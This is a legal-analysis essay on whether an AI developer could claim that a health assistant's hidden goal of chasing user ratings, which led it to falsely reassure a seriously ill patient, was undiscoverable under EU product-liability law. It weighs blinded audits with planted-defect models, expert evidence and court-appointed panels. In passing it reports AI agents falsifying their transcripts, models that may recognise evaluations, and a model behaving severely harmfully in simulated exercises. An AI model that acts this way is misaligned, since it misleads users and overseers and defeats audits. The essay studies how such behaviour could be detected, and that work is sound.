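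Suppose 20 teams each audit the real assistant, three harmless controls and two models with planted defects. Nine teams find the dangerous advice in the real assistant (45%), and the teams raise 3 false alarms in 60 audits of harmless models (5%). That would be strong evidence that the defect could be discovered. Although the company could point out that most teams failed, a developer could have hired two teams, and if their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would find the advice would be about 70% (1 − 0.55²).

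If all 20 teams miss the danger in the real assistant, the result would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a method that works up to about 14% of the time. The meaning of the failure also depends on the controls.

| Real assistant | Planted controls | Harmless controls | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Mostly found | Mostly cleared | The defect was discoverable with the listed methods |
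| Found | Mostly found | Often flagged | The alarms mean little unless a follow-up test could confirm them |
| Missed | Mostly found | Mostly cleared | The methods work, but probably not on this defect |
| Missed | Mostly missed | Mostly cleared | The methods or the auditors were weak, and the court cannot tell which |

The third result is close to the best evidence the company could hope for, though it covers only the methods on the list. The fourth leaves open whether better auditors would have found something, although it seems to favor the company because nobody found anything.

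A success shows only that the danger could be found with the methods available at a certain date. If the teams succeeded only with the second list of methods, the outcome of the case would depend on which date counts.

### Hindsight

Even if the auditors don't know the answer, the people who design the audit do. Once they know that the assistant reassured a seriously ill patient, tests of urgent symptoms with the rating box on the screen seem an obvious choice. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Anthropic had not thought to run such an exercise before, so the high rate is weak evidence about whether an auditor would have found the behaviour earlier. The court could reduce this problem by using test plans that developers or researchers had published by 2027.

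Hindsight can also make an ambiguous result look like a warning. Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned. A lawyer could present the small difference as a warning that Anthropic missed, even though a statistician might fairly have called it noise before the release.

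By 2035 the auditors may have read about the case. The court can look for auditors who have not, and afterwards ask each team to guess which model the lawsuit is about. If most guess correctly, the blinding has failed. Even auditors who have never heard of the case will have years of later experience that they cannot set aside.

Using an AI model as the investigator can partly solve the problem of hindsight. A model that finished training before the injury cannot have learned about it, and its skills date from the right period. But someone has to preserve that model as well as the one in the case, and it may belong to a developer outside the lawsuit. Its results would also be weak evidence of what a good human auditor could have done.

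The assistant may recognise the audit as a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. This is less of a flaw for the court's purposes than it seems, because auditors in 2027 would have had the same difficulty. If none of the methods on the list could get around it, their failure should count in the company's favour.

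### Lost versions and the company's control over access

A company that updates its assistant every few weeks may no longer have the version that answered the patient. A later version is a poor substitute, since an update may have strengthened or removed the tendency. The company could instead repeat the original training. When Szablewski and colleagues shuffled the order of the same training data, they could detect the cake-baking habit about as easily as before. When they planted the submarine habit with newly generated data, the results changed considerably. A retrained copy might therefore be acceptable if the company kept the exact data and settings, though this evidence comes from very small models. If the company has to reconstruct the data, tests on the copy may not show what tests on the original would have shown.

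The company also controls most of what an outsider would need to see. METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, excluded related incidents and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps. But it also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging future invitations from companies when making editorial judgements. Although the investigators say they stand by their conclusions, a court would want auditors who do not depend on the company's goodwill.

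Anthropic agreed to wider terms for METR's investigation of incidents at Anthropic: an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission for employees to share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months. A court can order access instead of negotiating for it. The weights could stay on the company's computers if the neutral expert checks that they match the preserved version. The expert would also have to assign the labels, so that the company cannot tell the auditors which model is its own.

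Even complete transcripts need checking, because a model may be able to falsify them. OpenAI's agents found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A health assistant that only answers questions has much less opportunity to falsify its transcripts. If a system can run commands, the neutral expert should compare its transcripts with records that the model could not alter.

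## How courts decide when experts disagree

A court-ordered audit would give the experts better evidence, but they would probably still disagree about what it means. The health company must prove that nobody could have discovered the dangerous advice, so it loses if the judge still cannot tell after hearing both experts. The patient's lawyer may also argue that the defence fails if even one respectable expert testifies that some method would have revealed the advice.

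Disagreement between experts does not by itself defeat the defence that a hidden goal was undetectable, because a judge can hear two qualified experts and find one of them convincing. Otherwise, the claimant would only have to hire an expert who disagreed. But disagreement doesn't protect the company either. In English medical negligence cases, a doctor can usually escape liability by showing that a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if other doctors would not. The company cannot win just by finding a responsible body of AI researchers who think hidden goals are undetectable, because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on whether the company behaved reasonably.

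How sure the judge has to be depends on the country. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (Bobek, 2017), written for a Court of Justice case about a vaccine, notes that the 1985 Directive leaves the standard of proof to national law. The 2024 Directive appears to do the same. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that every accessible method would have missed the danger. An Irish judge would find for the company, because Irish civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities. A German judge has to be convinced that the fact is true, with no doubt that would matter in practical life, and 60% falls well short of that.

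### One isolated opinion

The patient may not need to win the argument about detection if a single researcher warned of the danger before the injury. In his 1997 Opinion on the British version of the defence, Advocate General Tesauro wrote that a risk is no longer unforeseeable once there is "one isolated opinion" that the product may be defective or hazardous. He reasoned that one scientist's opinion may later become the general view. He also thought producers could protect themselves against foreseeable risks by doing more research or buying liability insurance.

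The European Court of Justice did not adopt this passage on the isolated opinion, which is in paragraph 22 of the Opinion. Its judgment never mentions that paragraph and endorses only paragraph 20, on industry practice. The Court did hold that the relevant knowledge includes "the most advanced level of such knowledge". That wording can cover a finding by one laboratory, since advanced knowledge often starts in one place, but it is much harder to read it as covering a guess.

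National judges may follow Tesauro anyway. In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), Mr Justice Burton of the High Court acknowledged that the European Court of Justice had not expressly approved the passage but wrote that it "is taken to be the state of the law". He did not need to rely on it, because the whole medical profession knew about the risk.

In a field as young as AI safety, researchers have already predicted almost everything, including models that flatter, cheat, sabotage and conceal. The defence may never be available for an AI system if one opinion is enough to defeat it. Hindsight adds to the problem by singling out the predictions that came true. Suppose that by January 2027 researchers have published 400 different predictions about how training on ratings could go wrong, and that 12 of them come true over the next ten years. After each of those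 12 kinds of injury, a lawyer can show the court the matching prediction. But a developer reading the literature in 2027 would have seen all 400 without knowing which 12 were right.

Tesauro would presumably answer that the company could have insured itself without knowing which predictions would come true. It could have, but insurance can also cover dangers that nobody has predicted, and the legislature still chose to exempt producers from liability for those. The High Court quoted a 1979 opinion in which the Economic and Social Committee, a European advisory body, feared that the high cost of insuring against unforeseeable risks would discourage innovation.

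A better limit is to ask whether the warning had any grounds that other researchers could check. American judges set a comparable limit when *Daubert* went back to the appeals court. Experts who had not based their opinions on independent research had to point to an objective source, because their own assurance was not enough. According to the National Academies, the source had to show that they had followed the scientific method as practised by at least "a recognized minority of scientists".

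For the health assistant, this would exclude a forum post from 2026 predicting that chatbots will kill people by flattering them. It would include a small study in which a researcher trained three health chatbots on users' ratings and found that one gave false reassurance in 8% of urgent cases. That study should count against the company even if every other researcher had dismissed it as a fluke. Tesauro's wording partly supports the distinction, because he was describing a scientific opinion about the product, and the forum post is neither scientific nor specifically about health assistants.

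### Predicting a danger and detecting it

Tesauro's passage does not cover a lone researcher's claim that a method could detect this kind of goal. A court should treat that claim differently from a warning about a danger, because a detection method matters only if it works. A warning puts producers on notice, so it matters even if no one can find the danger in a particular model.

Suppose that in 2026 one researcher published a tool for finding models that seek high ratings, and everyone else in the field thought it worthless. If a neutral expert runs the tool on the preserved assistant and it exposes the dangerous advice, then the means of discovery existed in 2027, despite the field's doubts. Burton quotes the product liability scholar Jane Stapleton, who wrote that the defence "only requires a defect to be discoverable by someone". If the tool fails on the assistant, its inventor's belief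 in it does not help the patient.

The company can reply that no sensible auditor in 2027 would have used a tool that almost every expert rejected. This reply helps only if "discoverable" means that a competent auditor would have found the hidden goal.

The difficult case is a tool that nobody can run any more, perhaps because the researcher never released the code. Under a strict reading of the burden of proof, the company loses if it cannot show that the tool would have failed, so an untestable claim in an old paper could defeat the defence. A sensible judge would first want some evidence that the tool had worked on something. The Directive does not expressly require such evidence, but an unsupported claim of success is weak evidence that the knowledge existed.

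### What the AI experts would disagree about

Much of the experts' argument would probably be about whether a tool reads a model's real reasoning. The patient's expert can point to the natural language autoencoder, which in 2026 showed what appeared to be one model's reasoning about a grader. The company's expert can reply that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that such tools did not help predict natural behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing take a middle position. They think the descriptions these tools produce are worth improving, even though they contain false claims.

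The court can avoid much of this dispute because the patient does not have to prove that the tool accurately described what the assistant was computing. If the description mentioned ratings, and that would have led an auditor to test the assistant with the rating box on the screen, the tool would have helped expose the danger even if its account of the reasoning was mostly wrong.

The experts would also disagree about whether a clean audit is evidence that a model has no hidden goals. The 2026 position paper on behavioural assurance argued that passing behavioural tests cannot show that hidden objectives are absent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues were more optimistic about audits in general, after their own audit distinguished the sabotaging models from the harmless ones. The disagreement is partly about how good the audit was, which affects how much weight a clean result deserves.

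Take a judge who starts out thinking it equally likely that the methods of 2027 could or could not have exposed the assistant's goal. Suppose the company's audit before launch would have caught 90% of the goals that those methods could expose. After a clean result, the chance that this goal was discoverable is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the audit would have caught only 20% of them, the chance is

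(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%,

which is hardly different from the 50% the judge started with. A clean audit can therefore be strong evidence for the company or nearly worthless, depending on a detection rate that someone has to measure. For deceptive aims, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubted in 2025 that anyone could measure it properly, for want of reliably labelled examples.

Experts may also disagree about whether a better-funded search would have succeeded. Work by Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026 gives a reason to think so, since AuditBench's investigator ignored evidence that a better investigator might have followed up. Neel Nanda's 2025 argument supports the opposite view, because if the errors are inherent in the tools, spending more on the same tools may only produce more of the same errors.

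Both experts could be right about different methods. The company should lose if auditors lacked only money, but not if they lacked the knowledge to make the tools work. An expert could test which they lacked by rerunning the 2027 methods with ten times the budget and checking whether the detection rate rises.

### Judges, juries and appointed experts

The blood case shows how an English judge sitting alone deals with a dispute like this. Burton heard about twenty days of evidence and read the scientific literature with the help of the lawyers and witnesses. The two sides had cut the thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of publications on this form of hepatitis down to four very full files and some supporting documents. Burton wrote that he had not needed to reject any of the experts' evidence and was not qualified to do so. He compared what they said with what they and others had published,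 and made allowances for what he called "over-enthusiasms".

The experts disagreed less than one might expect. The claimants' statistician approved of the defendants' statistical evidence, so Burton could use the same detection figures for both sides. The claimants' transfusion expert spoke highly of one surrogate test but had never supported the other. Harold Gunson, the defendants' most experienced witness, admitted that, looking back, he was concerned that Britain had not started routine screening until September 1991. Concessions like these are useful to a judge because loyalty to a client doesn't easily explain them.

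Before trial, an English judge can order the experts to meet and write a joint statement listing what they agree on, what they dispute and why. For the health assistant, they might agree that a method found planted goals in 45% of runs and raised false alarms in 5%, and dispute only whether those figures apply to a goal that came from users' ratings. The judge would then need to decide only that question, although the experts' agreement does not bind the parties unless they accept it.

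In an American jury trial, once the judge has admitted both experts, each side's lawyers challenge the other side's expert in cross-examination. Jurors usually give a verdict without reasons, so nobody can check whether they understood a detection rate or just preferred one witness. The judge can limit how confidently experts state their conclusions. The National Academies describe *United States v. Glynn*, in which the court allowed a ballistics expert to say only that a bullet fragment "more likely than not" came from the defendant's gun, because the method was too subjective to support a stronger claim. A judge could set the same limit for an expert who labels patterns inside a model.

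German and French courts appoint the expert themselves, which removes the suspicion that the expert is working for one side but can hide how much researchers disagree. An interpretability researcher may write quite a different report from a specialist in black-box testing, and a judge who hears from only one of them may never learn that the choice mattered. The court could reduce this risk by appointing both, or by instructing its expert to describe the views they reject.

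### The breast-implant panels

American federal judges can also appoint experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. They rarely do, but the lawsuits over silicone breast implants in the 1990s produced two panels of neutral scientists. Many women claimed the implants had caused immune and connective tissue diseases. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001), in *Neutral Science Panels*, compared the panels for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts.

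| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robert Jones | Sam Pointer |
| Lawsuits | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Task | Advise the judge on whether to admit the claimants' experts | Give videotaped testimony for trials around the country |
| Time | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the panel |

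Only Pointer used Rule 706. Jones wanted private advice rather than more witnesses, so he appointed technical advisers under other powers, though he later let the parties question them. Three of his four advisers found little scientific support for the claimants' experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the claimants' epidemiologists had mostly used accepted methods, but Jones excluded those epidemiologists' testimony.

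Pointer's panel had an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. He asked them whether the scientific literature supported concluding that the implants caused disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answer. The parties sent them more than 2,000 documents. In November 1998 the panel reported that it found no good evidence that the implants caused disease. The epidemiologist found no association between the implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The following April, lawyers for both sides questioned the four scientists over eight consecutive days. Hooper and colleagues note that later independent reviews agreed with both panels, and that the national report seemed to encourage settlements.

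A court should ask any panel on hidden goals Pointer's question about reasonable disagreement. The panel might answer that the goal was probably undiscoverable in 2027 but that a reasonable researcher could think otherwise. The judge would learn much more from that answer than from a bare conclusion, and in a country with a demanding standard of proof, the company might lose the case because of it.

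The national panel worked from existing research, which some people thought unfair to the women. Diana Zuckerman of the Institute for Women's Policy Research, quoted in California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*, accepted that the published studies contained no evidence of illness but said this was only "a little bit of the story". Gaps in the research hurt the women because they had to prove that the implants caused disease. In a case about hidden goals, gaps would hurt the company, because it would have to prove its defence. A literature review would also suit that defence better than it suited causation, because the defence depends partly on what researchers knew at the time, though someone would still have to test the assistant itself.

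In 1994, Pointer turned down an earlier proposal for a panel, partly because he thought the science was changing too fast. AI research changes even faster, but a panel on the development risks defence would only have to establish what knowledge was accessible on certain past dates, so methods invented while it worked would not make its report obsolete.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Pointer's panel and its lawyers cost about $2 million, or roughly $75 for each of the 27,000 lawsuits. A single patient's lawsuit could not justify even the $76,000 the Oregon panel cost, unless the injury was very serious. Hooper and colleagues advise judges to appoint such panels only in extraordinary cases. A hidden goal in a widely used assistant might qualify, because the same false reassurance could injure thousands of people and courts could use one report on the state of knowledge for all their claims.

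### Proof without scientific consensus

The Court of Justice had to decide how judges should handle unsettled science in *Sanofi Pasteur*, the case in which Bobek gave his Opinion. A Frenchman known as Mr W had three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. He developed the first symptoms of multiple sclerosis in August 1999 and died in 2011. To argue that the vaccine caused the disease, his family relied on the timing, his previous good health and the lack of any family history of it.

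The Paris appeal court rejected the claim. It noted that no scientific consensus existed that the vaccine could cause the disease, and that the disease had probably begun months or years before the first symptoms. It also noted that 92% to 95% of people with multiple sclerosis have no family history of it, so the lack of affected relatives proved very little.

In *N. W, L. W, C. W contre Sanofi Pasteur MSD SNC* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts may accept serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence of a defect and its effects, even if medical research neither confirms nor rules out a link between the product and the damage. If courts required conclusive proof from medical research, many victims could never establish liability. The Court's press release, *Where there is a lack of scientific consensus* (2017), adds two limits. After considering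 the producer's evidence, the national court must find that a defect is the most plausible explanation for the damage. And no member state may treat certain facts as automatic proof of causation, because that would shift the burden of proof that the Directive places on the victim.

Bobek had explained why a judge doesn't have to wait for a consensus. Scientists ask whether a product can cause a disease in general, while a judge has to decide whether it did in one case, and the two answers can differ. In their commentary *Causal Effect Relationship in Medical Cases*, the Polish legal scholars Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska (2021) approved of the judgment.

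The ruling helps the patient, who can prove that the assistant was defective even while researchers disagree about whether models have goals. Similar complaints from other users would help, as would replays of the conversation in which the assistant stops giving the false reassurance when the rating box is removed.

The company might try to use the same reasoning in its defence. It could argue that nobody can prove with scientific certainty that no method would have worked, so a court should accept dated literature surveys, failed audits and low detection rates instead. This is a fair argument about the type of evidence. The Court left it to national law to decide which evidence is admissible and how much it proves, and a judge can draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence for either side.

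The Court's reasons apply less easily to the company's defence. The Court rejected the demand for certainty because it would have undermined the producer's liability, whereas a strict standard for the defence strengthens that liability. The company's best reply is that the Court also wanted a fair apportionment of risk between the injured person and the producer, a principle the European Court of Justice had used in 1997 to explain why producers have defences at all. If a national court required certainty that no method existed anywhere, no producer could ever succeed. So *Sanofi Pasteur* gives the company a respectable argument against having to prove the defence with certainty, but the company still has to persuade the judge. It also gives the patient an argument against any rule that a clean independent audit automatically proves a defect undiscoverable, because such a rule would relieve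 the company of its burden of proof.

### Whether anyone is independent

In *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*, Jasanoff observed that American courts had an abundance of scientific evidence in the implant cases, most of it produced at the request of the parties. A dispute over hidden goals has a further problem, because AI developers do much of the research on detecting such goals and decide who may examine their models. Even an expert with no connection to the health company may have to rely on studies that its competitors paid for.

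Those competitors have an interest in the result, because any of them might need the same defence. When a developer admits that its tests can fail, it adds to a public record that hidden goals are hard to find, which can help it in court. There is no evidence that developers publish their failures for this reason, and several reports from Anthropic and OpenAI embarrassed them. A judge would normally believe such an admission because it seems to be against the company's interest, but here a court should not treat a report as more credible just because a developer wrote it about itself.

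The appeals court in *Daubert* trusted research that predates a lawsuit partly because such research normally has to meet certain standards to attract funding and institutional support. A developer's internal study may have had to satisfy only the developer, so predating the lawsuit is not enough reason to prefer it.

Courts could refuse to appoint anyone with ties to the industry, but Pointer rejected that approach because he thought it would rule out many of the best-qualified academics. When a lawyer asked one of his panel members whether any colleagues had grants from drug or device companies, the scientist joked that many of a faculty of 200 would lose their jobs without them. The shortage of independent experts is probably worse in AI, because few people outside the developers have ever audited a commercial model with full access to its weights. Courts could instead turn to government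 bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute or independent evaluators such as METR, although the evaluators depend on developers inviting them back.

Disclosure is more practical, though it went wrong with Pointer's panel. One member had declared a $5,000 contribution from a manufacturer towards a conference but not a $500 contribution from a second manufacturer. The member later had further contacts with the second company, including a half-day meeting for a $750 fee. The form told panel members to notify a selection committee of any changes, but that committee no longer existed. Nobody had screened a statistician whose other work was funded by the second company's foreign subsidiary. The claimants asked Pointer to remove the panel member and withdraw the whole report. He refused because he found the work unbiased and the instructions unclear, but he let their lawyers question the member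 about the matter at length.

Hooper and colleagues recommend a written questionnaire, a procedure for reporting conflicts of interest that arise later, and checks on everyone who helps the experts. For AI researchers, the questionnaire would also need to cover shares in AI developers, free computing time and access to unreleased models. A judge can learn about a connection from disclosure, but not how much it influenced the expert.

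The court can also make the parties more equal by giving the patient's expert the same access to the model and training data as the company's expert. Bobek thought national rules of evidence could correct an imbalance of information between consumers and producers, provided they did not reverse the burden of proof in practice. The company already carries that burden for the development risks defence, so it has little basis for objecting that equal access would reverse it. But access is of limited use if the patient cannot pay for the computing power or find a qualified expert willing to testify against a possible future employer.
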